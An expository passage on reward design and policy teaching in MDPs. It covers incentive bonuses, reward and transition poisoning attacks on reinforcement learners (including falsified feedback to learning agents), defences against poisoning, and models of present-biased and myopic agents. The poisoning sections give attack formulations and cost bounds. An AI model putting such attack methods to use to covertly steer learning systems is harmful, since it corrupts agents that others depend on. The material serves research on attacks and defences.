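Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and write them as a list $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the table when he takes action $a$ everywhere. The value of each state under $\pi$ is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

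$$V = R + \gamma P_\pi V, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rest of the derivation, which Oh sets out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, takes one step. The agent collects the same reward in a state whatever he does there, so his actions differ only in where they lead. The policy is optimal if, in every state, its action leads to places at least as valuable on average as those any other action leads to. In symbols, $P_\pi V \ge P_a V$ for every action $a$, or

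$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Once the principal has chosen a target policy, everything here except $R$ is a known number, and the inequalities are linear in the rewards. She needs one inequality for each alternative action in each state. With 20 states and five actions, that makes 80 inequalities, compared with the 95 trillion policies she faces if she has not chosen a target. Checking single deviations is enough because if any other policy were better, changing the target policy's action in one state would also be an improvement.

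A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities because it makes the agent indifferent between all policies. Putting the small margin $\sigma$ from the previous section on the right-hand side rules out such ties.

If she knows the agent's rewards, she can now look for the cheapest bonuses. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, present a linear program for this problem. The workshop paper by Zhang and Parkes gives the program in essentially this form:

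$$\min_{c}\; V_c(\text{start}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(R + c) \ge \sigma, \quad c \ge 0, \quad V_c(\text{start}) \le B.$$

The first constraint applies wherever $a$ differs from the target's action. $V_c$ is the discounted total of bonuses the agent expects to collect under the target policy, and $B$ is her cap on it. This total is linear in $c$ because the target determines how often he visits each state. With an open target, it depends jointly on the bonuses and the policy, and for that case Zhang and Parkes needed the mixed integer program described earlier. If the linear program has no solution, no permitted bonuses induce the target with margin $\sigma$.

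In the opposed version of the three rooms, the smallest bonus for reaching room 3 is again 2 if the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor. The inequality for room 1 requires a bonus of only 1, so it does not raise this minimum.

### From bonuses to attacks

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, pose the same problem for an attacker. She knows the environment, has a target policy $\pi_\dagger$, and alters the rewards or the transition probabilities so that the target beats every other policy by a margin $\epsilon$. For an attack on rewards, she solves

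$$\min_{\hat R}\; \lVert \hat R - R \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi_\dagger) \ge \rho(\pi) + \epsilon \;\text{ for every other policy } \pi.$$

The score $\rho(\pi)$ is the average reward per step under the altered rewards $\hat R$, in a process that never ends and where every policy keeps returning the agent to every state. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) extend the analysis to discounted rewards and to attackers who alter rewards and transitions together. Here too, the attacker only has to check policies that differ from the target policy in a single state.

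The attacker tries to minimize the size of the alteration, which stands for the risk of detection. The exponent $p$ sets how individual changes combine. With $p = 1$ the size is their sum, with $p = 2$ it is the square root of the sum of their squares, and as $p$ goes to infinity only the largest change counts. Suppose that an attacker in the opposed three-room example may alter only the payoffs for the two exits and for room 3, and that the agent breaks ties in her favor. The smallest possible sum of changes is 2. For $p = 2$ and for the largest change, her best attack is to raise $R_{end}$ by 1 and lower the payoff for the exit in room 2 by 1, which gives sizes of about 1.41 and 1 respectively.

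If she can only lower rewards, the smallest total change that works is 3. She has to cut the reward for the exit in room 2 from 3 to 1 and the reward for the exit in room 1 from 2 to 1. Cutting only the reward in room 2 would fail for the same reason that locking only that exit did.

The size of the alteration is a poor predictor of what either party gains or loses. In all three cases below, the agent walks to room 3.

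| What the principal does | Total change | What she pays | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a real bonus of 2 in room 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Imposes real fines on both exits | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes him believe that room 3 pays 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The bonus and the false belief change the reward function in the same way and lead to the same policy. But an agent offered the bonus actually receives it, while a misled agent reaches room 3 and gets only the original reward of 1. The main differences between the two problems follow from this.

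| | Policy teaching | Reward poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | the principal, and the agent keeps any bonuses | the attacker |
| Cost | expected payments under the induced policy | size of the alteration |
| Punishments | ruled out | allowed |
| Does the agent know of the change? | yes, he plans with the bonuses in mind | no, he takes the altered rewards for the real ones |
| Target | one given policy, or whichever is best for the principal | one given policy |

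These differences do not affect the optimality inequalities. Rakhsha and colleagues list Zhang and Parkes's work among earlier studies of poisoning attacks, although Zhang and Parkes wrote about gold stars and television time.

### What an attack costs

An attacker who can alter rewards always succeeds, because she can make every alternative to the target as unattractive as she likes. (A principal with a capped budget and no power to punish has no such guarantee.) Rakhsha and colleagues prove this and bound the cost, using a quantity that measures how tempting each deviation is. Take an agent who follows the target except that he chooses action $a$ whenever he is in state $s$, and call his policy $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$. Then

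$$\chi_\epsilon(s,a) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\rho(\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}) - \rho(\pi_\dagger) + \epsilon}{\mu(s)}\right\},$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the share of his time he spends in $s$ and both scores use the original rewards. Suppose that the deviation raises his average reward from 1.0 to 1.2, the margin is 0.1, and he is in $s$ a quarter of the time. The attacker has to lower the deviation's score by 0.3, so she must cut the reward for $a$ in $s$ by $0.3/0.25 = 1.2$. If she cuts every such reward by its own $\chi_\epsilon$, the attack works, and this gives the upper bound in

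$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\, \lVert \chi_\epsilon \rVert_\infty \;\le\; \lVert \hat R - R \rVert_p \;\le\; \lVert \chi_\epsilon \rVert_p .$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the possible next states of two actions overlap, for the pair of actions that overlap least. In the four-state chain from Rakhsha and colleagues' simulations, an action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the agent to a random state. This makes $\alpha$ equal to 0.1, and the two bounds differ by a factor of 20 when only the largest change counts toward the cost. If two actions can never lead to the same state, $\alpha$ is zero and the lower bound is trivial. The bounds are therefore more useful for understanding what drives the cost than for predicting it. The attacker can compute the exact cost anyway, because the reward problem is a convex program.

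Transitions are harder to exploit. If all rewards are equal, every policy earns the same, and no rearrangement of the transitions can make one better than another. Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for success, based on an attack that redirects unwanted actions towards the least valuable state. For every action $a$ that does not already lose to the target by the margin, they require

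$$\left[R(s,\pi_\dagger(s)) - R(s,a)\right] + \left[\bar V(s) - V_{\min}\right] - \delta\,(V_{\max} - V_{\min}) \;\ge\; \epsilon\,(1 + D).$$

$\bar V(s)$ is the expected value of the next state if the agent follows the target, and $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest state values. The first bracket is the target action's immediate advantage, and the second is what the agent loses if he ends up in the worst state. The third term accounts for the limit on the attacker, who may reduce a transition probability only to a fraction $\delta$ of its original value and so can never send him to the worst state with certainty. $D$ is the longest expected time that the target policy takes to get from one state to another. An agent diverted by the attacker may need $D$ steps to return, so he repeats the mistake only about once in $1 + D$ steps, and each mistake has to lose him that much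 more reward.

The same obstacle appears in the opposed three-room example. The attacker can change where actions lead, but no such change makes moving on from room 2 better for the agent than taking the 3 there. She could, however, make the exit in room 2 lead into room 3, so that he would collect his 3 by leaving and then another 1 in room 3. A principal who wants him in room 3 would then get her 10, but an attacker who requires one particular policy would still fail. Fixing the target policy makes the computation easier but can rule out the best design.

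In the chain simulations, attacks on rewards required larger changes as the margin increased, but they always worked. Attacks on transitions became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85. Transition attacks also took much longer to compute, because changing the transitions alters the share of time the agent spends in each state, and the problem is not convex. With 100 states, computing an attack took 157 seconds for transitions and 0.8 seconds for rewards.

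An attacker who can alter both rewards and transition probabilities has to choose between them. Rakhsha and colleagues weight each unit of reward change by $C_r$ and each unit of probability change by $C_p$. Moving probability from one destination to another counts twice, since one entry falls and another rises. Making an action unattractive this way therefore takes less weighted change than lowering its reward if the two destinations differ in value by more than $2C_p/(\gamma C_r)$. In their simulations, where $C_r = 3$, $C_p = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that threshold is about 0.67. Combined attacks could require much less weighted change than attacks on rewards or transitions alone.

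### A victim who is still learning

So far, we have assumed that the agent receives a complete description of the environment and plans from it. Rakhsha and colleagues also consider an agent who starts out ignorant of the rewards and transitions and learns by trial and error. Whenever he acts, the attacker intercepts the feedback and shows him a reward and a next state drawn from the altered environment, so he gradually learns to do well in that environment.

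She cannot dictate his actions while he explores, so she wants the share of steps on which he departs from the target to shrink. The theorem relates this share to the learner's regret, which is the gap between what the best policy would have earned over $T$ steps and what he actually earned. In the altered environment the target is the best policy, and every departure from it is costly to him. A learner with little regret cannot have departed often. The expected share of departures is at most

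$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon\, T}\left(\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] + 2\lVert V^{\pi_\dagger} \rVert_\infty\right),$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest share of time that an agent who deviates from the target in a single state can spend in that state, and $V^{\pi_\dagger}$ gives the state values under the target, measured relative to its average reward. If his regret grows like the square root of $T$, then a hundred times as many steps makes the bound about ten times smaller. The better he is at learning, the sooner he does what the attacker wants. For discounted rewards there is a similar result, based on the number of clearly inferior actions the learner takes.

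Learning also changes which attack requires the smallest total change to the rewards. Suppose the agent goes through the three rooms 1,000 times. If the attacker raises $R_{end}$ by 2, she has to falsify his feedback each time he reaches room 3, which he eventually does on every run, so the changes add up to as much as 2,000. If she lowers the exit rewards instead, she has to intervene only when he tries an exit. If he tries each exit 50 times before giving up on it, the changes total 150, plus a little extra for the margin. Against a planner, raising $R_{end}$ was the smaller change (2 compared with 3).

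Rakhsha and colleagues have the attacker leave the rewards and transitions of the target policy's actions unchanged, so the attacker alters the environment less on average as the agent departs from that policy less often. The restriction also simplifies the computation, because the target policy's values stay fixed and the problem splits into a separate convex program for each unwanted action in each state. However, attacking a planning agent takes larger changes under this restriction, since it rules out some of the smallest changes that would work.

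The simulations used environments with four and nine states, and the attacker knew the environment but not the learning algorithm. Against an algorithm with guaranteed low regret, both the departures and the average cost kept falling. Against Q-learning, a standard method that updates its Q-value estimates after each step, they levelled off because the learner kept trying random actions at a constant rate. Attacks that also altered the target's rewards and transitions had about the same cost at every step, so their total cost grew in proportion to time.

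### Ruling out actions without choosing a policy

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, use the attacker's methods for a more benign purpose. Their principal wants the agent to avoid certain actions in certain states, such as those that lead to the edge of a cliff, but has no particular policy in mind. Within those limits, she wants him to do well under the original rewards. She can raise or lower any reward, and she tries to minimize a combination of the size of the changes and his loss of performance. To be safe, she requires every policy within $\epsilon$ of his best under the altered rewards to be acceptable.

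They call this a dual to reward poisoning. It is much harder than reward poisoning, even though the principal accepts many policies where the attacker accepts only one. Even if she ignores performance and only wants the smallest alteration, it is NP-hard to find one whose size is within a factor of nearly $\sqrt{|S||A|}$ of the smallest, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 20 states and five actions, this square root is 10. Unlike the knapsack proof, this one involves no budget, so the difficulty comes from choosing the target policy. There can be exponentially many acceptable policies, and she has to find one that a small alteration can induce.

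The problem is easy if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. The agent then has no reason to look ahead, so the designer can treat each state separately. She picks the best permitted action, raises its reward, and lowers any competing reward above a threshold to that threshold. At the optimal threshold, the amount she adds equals the total she cuts. Suppose two forbidden actions have rewards of 10 and 8, and the only permitted action has a reward of 4 and must beat each of them by at least 1. The threshold is then 7. She cuts the forbidden rewards by 3 and 1 and raises the permitted one by 4, to 8. With $p = 2$, the size of this change is about 5.1, compared with 7 if she only raised the permitted reward.

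For other MDPs, Banihashem and colleagues choose a single permitted policy and induce it as an attacker would. They prove that the combined cost of the best such choice is between

$$\left(\lambda + \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\right)\Delta \quad \text{and} \quad \left(\lambda + \frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\right)\Delta + \frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S||A|}.$$

$\Delta$ is the score the agent loses by following the best permitted policy instead of the best policy overall, $\lambda$ is the weight on performance, and $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in a state it visits. With $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\mu_{\min} = 0.01$, the multiplier on $\Delta$ ranges from 1.05 to 101.

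The algorithm starts from the best permitted policy, forbids one of its actions that looks hard to induce, finds the best remaining policy, and keeps it if the combined cost falls. In a simulated garden where the agent likes to walk on the grass, the best permitted policy took a detour to the same goal and had a combined cost of 9.46. The search reduced this to 7.92 by sending the agent to a different goal, which was worse under the original rewards but easier to induce. In the cliff example, the search found nothing better than its starting point. The experiments compare the algorithm with simpler methods, so they do not show how far its results are from the optimum.

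### What a victim can guarantee

An agent who suspects tampering can look for signs of it by assuming that the attacker changed the rewards no more than necessary. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker made the smallest change, measured with $p = 2$, that gives her target the margin $\epsilon$. The actions she had to hold back then end up exactly $\epsilon$ behind the target, which gives the agent a clue to what the attacker changed.

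An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 3 and 1. An attacker wants the second action to look better by a margin of 0.1, so she changes the rewards the agent sees to 1.95 and 2.05. If the agent knows this margin, he can infer that the true rewards are $1.95 + t$ and $2.05 - t$ for some $t \ge 0$, but not how large $t$ is. His best guarantee comes from taking each action half the time, which gives an average reward of 2 whatever $t$ is. If he took the second action more often, a large enough $t$ would make his losses unlimited. If he took it less often, he would get slightly less than 2 when $t$ is zero. In this example, he would have averaged 1 by following the altered rewards and 3 by knowing the true ones.

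The general defence works the same way. The agent maximises his score under the altered rewards, but only among policies that could not do worse if the attacker had changed more than he thinks. A linear program finds such a policy, and the policy's true score is at least its score under the altered rewards. The agent can compute that second score, so he has a lower bound on his true score without knowing the true rewards, which an undefended agent does not have.

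The defence's advantage over simply obeying is less certain. In the repeated choice, it halves his loss, from 2 to 1. Banihashem and colleagues prove that a factor of about one half holds whenever actions do not affect future states and the defence gives up little under the altered rewards. As actions affect future states more, the factor rises towards one, and beyond a certain point there may be no such guarantee. If the defence policy is less well aligned with one of the suspected changes than the target is, the defended agent can do worse than the obedient one by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the true reward function, though the floor still holds.

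The agent also has to guess how large the attacker's margin might be. If he guards against margins of up to 0.05 in the example and sees a gap of 0.1, he concludes that nobody has interfered and does what she wants. If he guards against every margin, he distrusts honest rewards too. With true payoffs of 3 and 1 and no attacker, he would still take each action half the time and earn 2 on average. An attacker who knows how he chooses could defeat a guard against margins of up to 0.2 by raising hers from 0.1 to 0.3, which would increase the size of her alteration only from about 1.48 to 1.63. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may respond to the defence this way and leave that game for future work.

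In simulations, the defence did considerably better than obedience as long as the agent did not underestimate the margin. In the four-state chain it scored 0.03, against 0.34 for the truly best policy and, apparently, −0.42 for the attacker's target. (The paper's caption gives −0.42 as the target's score under the altered rewards, but the target must have the highest score there, so the figures seem to be swapped.) Random noise hurt the defence more when it was added to the rewards after the attack than before it, because it changed the exact gaps used to identify which actions the attacker held back. Accepting approximate gaps made the defence more robust, but could lower its score when there was no noise. An attacker might therefore add noise on purpose, which would also break the assumption that her alteration is the smallest possible.

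Other defences assume a limit on the amount of tampering but nothing about its purpose. Banihashem and colleagues contrast their approach with learners that tolerate arbitrary corruption in a limited number of episodes. Related certified defences come with a proof of how much harm a given amount of tampering can do. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops one for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

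*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises which linear MDPs an attacker can exploit and which are inherently robust. In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a limited number of features. In the setting of Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker can alter the reward for each action in each state separately and always succeeds. But if the altered rewards must still be linear in shared features, raising the reward for one action also raises it for similar actions, and some targets may be out of reach. The 2026 paper suggests that its results could help designers build learning settings that resist poisoning. However, a principal who offers honest bonuses through the same features faces the same restriction, so an environment that protects the agent from an attacker may also prevent a parent or teacher from changing the agent's behaviour.

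## Which models replace the perfectly rational agent?

Most of the principals and attackers described so far face an agent who works out his best policy and follows it. But people often look only a little way ahead, or make a sensible plan and drop it when the time comes. A principal who assumes they are perfectly rational may choose the wrong design, even if she knows exactly what they want.

### Discount functions

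Yu and Ho, in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, keep the MDP and change the weight the agent gives to later payoffs. A discount function $d(t)$ gives the weight he attaches now to a payoff $t$ steps ahead. Different functions describe different agents:

| Agent | $d(t)$ | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma^t$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short-sighted, $\tau = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma^t$ if $t \le \tau$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
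| Myopic | the same, with $\tau = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Present-biased, $k = 1$ | $1/(1 + kt)$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

To illustrate present bias, Yu and Ho use a choice between 10 dollars in 100 days and 11 dollars in 101 days. Most people prefer to wait the extra day for 11 dollars, but many take the 10 if the choice is between today and tomorrow. The present-biased formula reproduces this reversal. With $k = 0.2$ per day, 11 dollars tomorrow are worth $11/1.2$, or about 9.17, which is less than 10 dollars today. A hundred days ahead, the 11 dollars are worth about 0.52 and the 10 dollars about 0.48, so the agent prefers to wait. An agent with a constant discount factor cannot reverse its choice like this, because an extra day always multiplies a payoff by the same $\gamma$.

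An agent who changes his mind needs a more elaborate Q-value, with one index for the time $t$ at which he is thinking and another for the number of steps $j$ until he would act. Yu and Ho's perceived Q-value is, in slightly different notation,

$$Q(s,a,t,j) = d(j)\, r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=j+1}^{T-t} d(i)\, r\big(s_{t+i},\, \pi(s_{t+i}, t, i)\big)\right].$$

Here $T$ is the last time step, and $\pi(s,t,i)$ is the action that the agent at time $t$ expects to take $i$ steps later if he is then in state $s$. He now takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a,t,0)$, and the values for larger $j$ only describe his plans.

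In the aligned version of the three rooms, leaving room 1 pays 2, leaving room 2 pays 3 and reaching room 3 pays 5. In room 1, the agent with $k = 1$ values leaving from room 2 at 3/2 and going on to room 3 at 5/3, so he expects to go on. In room 2, he values leaving at 3 and going on at only 5/2, so he leaves. His preference reverses because both rewards are now one step closer, which raises the value of the immediate one by more.

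### What each agent needs

Without a bonus, the present-biased agent leaves room 1 at once, because his best plan from there is worth 5/3 to him and leaving gives him 2.

A principal who looks only at that first decision might offer 1/3 for moving on from room 1. This closes the gap, and the agent sets out for room 3. But in room 2 he prefers 3 to 5/2 and leaves, contrary to his plan, so the principal has spent 1/3 and gets nothing. She has to set the bonus in room 2 first, where 1/2 for moving on is just enough. In room 1, the agent values that bonus at 1/4 because it is one step away. This leaves a gap of $2 - 5/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$, which she must add as a bonus in room 1, for a total of 7/12.

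When the agent gets the bonus matters too. If she added it to the reward in room 3, he would halve it while choosing in room 2, so she would need a full 1. A rational agent who does not discount would respond the same way wherever along the path she put the bonus.

The myopic agent cares only about immediate reward. Moving on gives him none in either room, so the principal has to offer bonuses equal to the exit rewards, 2 in room 1 and 3 in room 2. The short-sighted agent with $\tau = 1$ needs no bonus. From room 1 he sees the 3 in room 2 and moves on to collect it. Once there, he sees the 5 in room 3 and moves on again. Like the present-biased agent, he changes his plan, but his new plan is better than the old one.

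The table shows the smallest announced bonuses for moving on that bring each agent to room 3, assuming the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor. The last column gives the total for the opposed version, where the reward in room 3 is only 1.

| Agent | Aligned: without bonuses he | Bonus in room 1 | Bonus in room 2 | Total, aligned | Total, opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | reaches room 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
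| Short-sighted, $\tau = 1$ | reaches room 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Present-biased, $k = 1$ | leaves room 1 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 7/12 | 35/12 |
| Myopic | leaves room 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

With a myopic agent, the principal's cost is the same in both versions, because the agent ignores the reward in room 3 whether or not he would like it.

### Designing for the wrong agent

A principal who mistakes a myopic agent for a rational one leaves the aligned rooms as they are and gets nothing. If she knew he was myopic and had a budget of 5, she would get 10. Yu and Ho give the general result in Lemma 1 of their paper. If a principal designs for a standard agent but faces a boundedly rational one (their term for short-sighted), she can get an arbitrarily small fraction of what she would have gotten by designing for the agent she actually faces.

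The lemma is about the worst case. With $\tau = 1$ the agent is also short-sighted, and the principal loses nothing by treating him as rational in the three rooms. To measure how much short-sightedness and present bias reduce her payoff in less extreme cases, Yu and Ho simulated agents on 1,000 random grids, each with 100 squares and a horizon of 20 steps. The agents had the same rewards as the principal, so she had no reason to intervene if they planned perfectly. Yu and Ho varied $\tau$ from 0 to 9 and $k$ from 0.1 to 10, and report that stronger biases could reduce her payoff significantly. The grids contained small regions of moderately high reward and a better region elsewhere. This kind of layout traps an agent who does not look far enough ahead.

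A principal who assumes the wrong model can also make matters worse. Suppose that the principal locks the exit in room 2 of the aligned version, so that nothing there can tempt the agent. This doesn't affect the rational agent, who was going to room 3 anyway. It helps with the present-biased agent, because a bonus of 1/3 in room 1 is now enough to get him to room 3. But the short-sighted agent with $\tau = 1$ was going to room 2 only for the 3 he could collect there. With that exit locked, he sees nothing worth having one step ahead, so he exits from room 1 with 2.

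### Naive and sophisticated agents

The present-biased agent in these examples is what economists call naive, because he does not know that he will change his mind. A sophisticated agent has the same bias but knows that he will still have it later. In an example from a lecture by Laibson (2018), a naive smoker says he will quit next week, though he has failed for years, while a sophisticated smoker wishes he would quit then but says he won't. In the notation above, the sophisticated agent replaces the action he would now like to take later, $\pi(s,t,j)$, with the one he will actually take, $\pi(s,t+j)$.

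In the three rooms with $k = 1$, a bonus of 1/3 in room 1 moves the naive agent as far as room 2 but doesn't move the sophisticated agent. He knows that he would leave room 2 with 3, which is worth 3/2 to him now, and the bonus raises that only to 11/6, still less than 2. The full set of bonuses, 1/12 and 1/2, works for both agents because it changes what they will actually do in room 2, so they then expect the same thing.

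Much of the economic literature uses simpler weights, in which a payoff now counts $b$ times as much as any later payoff and all later payoffs count equally. With $b = 2$, a reward one step ahead is worth half its value, as it is with $k = 1$, but so is a reward two steps ahead. This changes what happens in the aligned rooms. The naive agent now sets out without any bonus, since going to room 3 is worth 5/2 to him, but then leaves from room 2 with a payoff of 3. The sophisticated agent foresees this, values the 3 at 3/2 and leaves from room 1 with a payoff of 2, so he ends up with less than the naive agent even though he understands himself better.

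*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes a similar case. Someone with one free cinema ticket can use it on any of four Saturdays, when the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him. A person without present bias waits for the last film. With $b = 2$, the naive person expects to wait too, but on the third Saturday he takes the 8, because the 13 a week later feels like 6.5. The sophisticated person knows he would take the 8 on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday he would therefore take the 5, since 8 next week feels like 4. By the same reasoning, he takes the 3 on the first Saturday.

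The ranking tends to reverse for unpleasant tasks. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) models a task as a network without loops, in which every step has a cost and the agent has to get from the start to a goal. At each point he multiplies the cost of the next step by $b$ and adds the later costs at face value, which is equivalent to dividing the later costs by $b$ and leaving the next one unchanged. In one of the paper's networks, finishing the task immediately costs 1, and each delay costs nothing but multiplies the cost of finishing by a number slightly below $b$. If $b = 2$ and the multiplier is 1.9, finishing at the next step always seems slightly less costly than finishing now, since a later cost of 1.9 counts as 0.95. A naive agent therefore keeps delaying. If he can delay at most ten times, he incurs a cost of about 613 for a task he could have finished at a cost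 of 1.

The naive agent's cost can thus grow exponentially with the size of the network. Kleinberg and Oren also prove that this happens only if the network contains a large structure of the same kind, a chain of postponements with a path to the goal from every step.

A sophisticated agent in the same position finishes at once. He foresees that if he waits one step he will wait another, and a cost of 3.61 later is worse than a cost of 1 now, even when he doubles the immediate cost. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) proves that in any such network his total cost is at most $b$ times the lowest possible. In networks where every step brings a reward instead of a cost, however, the paper shows that the sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share of the best total, while the naive agent always collects at least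 $1/b$ of it. Because the sophisticated agent is pessimistic about his later self, he gets an unpleasant task out of the way, but he also takes a small reward before his later self can take a slightly larger one. These are worst cases, and the paper gives examples in which a naive agent incurs a lower cost than a sophisticated one.

People seem to be somewhere between naive and sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the use of Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence of sophistication, because people who trusted their later selves would not need to bind them. They also note that people who have repeatedly failed to resist food or quit smoking still predict that they will manage tomorrow. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a survey by DellaVigna, who concludes from several lines of evidence that most people know about their bias but underestimate it. In the worst case, even an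 agent who partly knows its bias $b$ but underestimates it can spend exponentially more effort than necessary, as a fully naive agent can. An agent who overestimates the bias as $b'$ never spends more than $b'$ times the minimum.

### Removing options and raising rewards

Having fewer options never helps a rational agent, but it can help a present-biased one, and a principal with no money to spend can use this. With $b = 2$, locking the exit in room 2 of the aligned version brings both the naive and the sophisticated agent to room 3 without any bonus, since 5/2 is more than the 2 in room 1. The sophisticated agent would ask for the lock himself, while the naive agent would see no point in it because he believes he is going to room 3 anyway.

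Kleinberg and Oren describe a student on a three-week course who must complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if he does no project, 4 if he does one and 9 if he does both, and finishing the course is worth 16 to him. With $b = 2$, later effort and the final reward count for half. At the start of the second week, with nothing done, one project a week feels like $4 + 4/2 = 6$ and leaving both to the last week feels like $1 + 9/2 = 5.5$, so he waits. In the last week the two projects take 9 units of effort and the reward feels like 8, so he drops the course. If the instructor makes one project due by the end of the second week, which only removes the option of leaving both to the last week, he does it and finishes the course.

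Removing options can also backfire with a naive agent, because he may reach the goal only if an option he never uses is available. Kleinberg and Oren construct a network in which the agent sets out by one route, later finds its next step too demanding, and reaches the goal by another. He would not have set out if he had known he would take the second route. They compare him to someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert performer, settles for less, and still benefits. They admit that a designer who builds such a network on purpose may be deceiving the agent. A sophisticated agent cannot be misled in this way. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if he will follow a path in a larger network, he will also follow it when it is the only path.

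He can respond strangely to rewards, however. In one of their examples, an agent with $b = 2$ pays 3 for the first step of a task. He can then finish for another 3, or move at no cost to a further point from which finishing costs 5. The results for different rewards at the end are these:

| Reward | What he foresees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | at the further point finishing would feel like 10, so he would quit there; he rules it out and finishes directly | starts, since the task feels like $2 \times 3 + 3 = 9$ |
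| 10 | he would no longer quit there, and would choose it, since 5 later beats 3 now doubled | does not start, since the task feels like $2 \times 3 + 5 = 11$ |
| 11 | the same | starts, and takes the more expensive route |

If the principal raises the reward from 9 to 10, this agent no longer finishes. That cannot happen with a naive agent in this model, because his choice of route does not depend on the final reward, and a larger reward only makes him less likely to give up.

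### Random error

Present bias pushes the agent towards whatever comes sooner. People also make mistakes that don't favour a particular direction, and soft-max choice is one way to describe them. We used it earlier to make the principal's problem smooth, as Yu and Ho also do. Under soft-max choice, the agent usually takes the better action and errs more often when less is at stake. With $\beta = 1$, he takes the worse of two actions about 12% of the time if it is worse by 2, and about 45% of the time if it is worse by 0.2.

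Shared interests then no longer guarantee the principal the best outcome. In the aligned rooms, a soft-max agent with $\beta = 1$ who allows for his own later mistakes moves on from room 1 with probability 0.94 and from room 2 with probability 0.88. He reaches room 3 about 83% of the time, so the principal expects 8.3 instead of 10. A bonus of 1 for moving on from room 2 raises this to about 9.3.

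An agent can be both error-prone and biased, and greater care (a higher $\beta$) reduces only the error. In room 2 of the aligned version, an agent with $k = 1$ values moving on at 5/2 and the alternative at 3, so he considers moving on a mistake. He does it 18% of the time with $\beta = 3$, but less than 1% of the time with $\beta = 10$. For an agent without present bias, the same increase in $\beta$ makes moving on more likely. A principal who tries to help a biased agent by giving him more time to think may therefore make his choices worse.

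The soft-max model has some odd consequences if the principal takes it literally. Choice probabilities depend on $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in value, so an estimate of $\beta$ from a game played for points is of little use for predicting play in the same game for dollars. The model also counts identical actions separately. If room 2 had two identical exits, an agent with $\beta = 1$ would move on with probability 0.79 instead of 0.88. Adding a second door into room 3 instead would raise the probability from 0.88 to 0.94. A principal could therefore improve her results just by adding doors, which is hard to believe of an agent who can see that they all lead to the same place. Finally, the model gives every mistake some probability, however much value it loses, whereas an ε-optimal agent may do anything that loses him no more than ε.

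### Beliefs, habits and attention

In all these models, the agent knows where each action leads, what reward it gives and which bonuses the principal has announced, though he may be wrong about his own future choices. An agent who wrongly believes that room 3 gives a reward of 1 will leave room 2 with his reward of 3, just as the present-biased agent does. The principal could bring him to room 3 by telling him the true reward, but this would not help the present-biased agent, who already knows it.

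The short-sighted model partly covers missing information, since Yu and Ho intend it both for agents who cannot reason beyond $\tau$ steps and for agents who have no information beyond them. The remedies differ, because a signpost about later steps helps only the second kind of agent. The first could not use the information. The formula also gives everything beyond $\tau$ steps a value of zero, while a person who can't see into the next room may well assume that it is about as good as the last one.

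The models also leave out habits, because the agent's choice depends on the state and the time, not on his past actions. One could add past actions to the state, and O'Donoghue and Rabin note that their framework lets a person's enjoyment depend on past consumption. But this enlarges the principal's problem, since with five actions, recording only the most recent one multiplies the number of states by up to five. Sunk costs raise the same difficulty. A discount function applies only to present and future outcomes, so past effort doesn't influence the agent, whereas people often carry on because of the effort they have already made. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan added this tendency to the network model in *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017). They found that an agent who foresees neither his present bias nor his sensitivity to sunk costs can put far more effort into reaching a goal than the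 goal is worth to him.

*Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) also mentions a version of the network model in which the strength of the bias varies at random from step to step, and another in which the agent knows only that it lies within some range. If the bias varies, a bonus just large enough for its average strength would fail whenever the bias is stronger.

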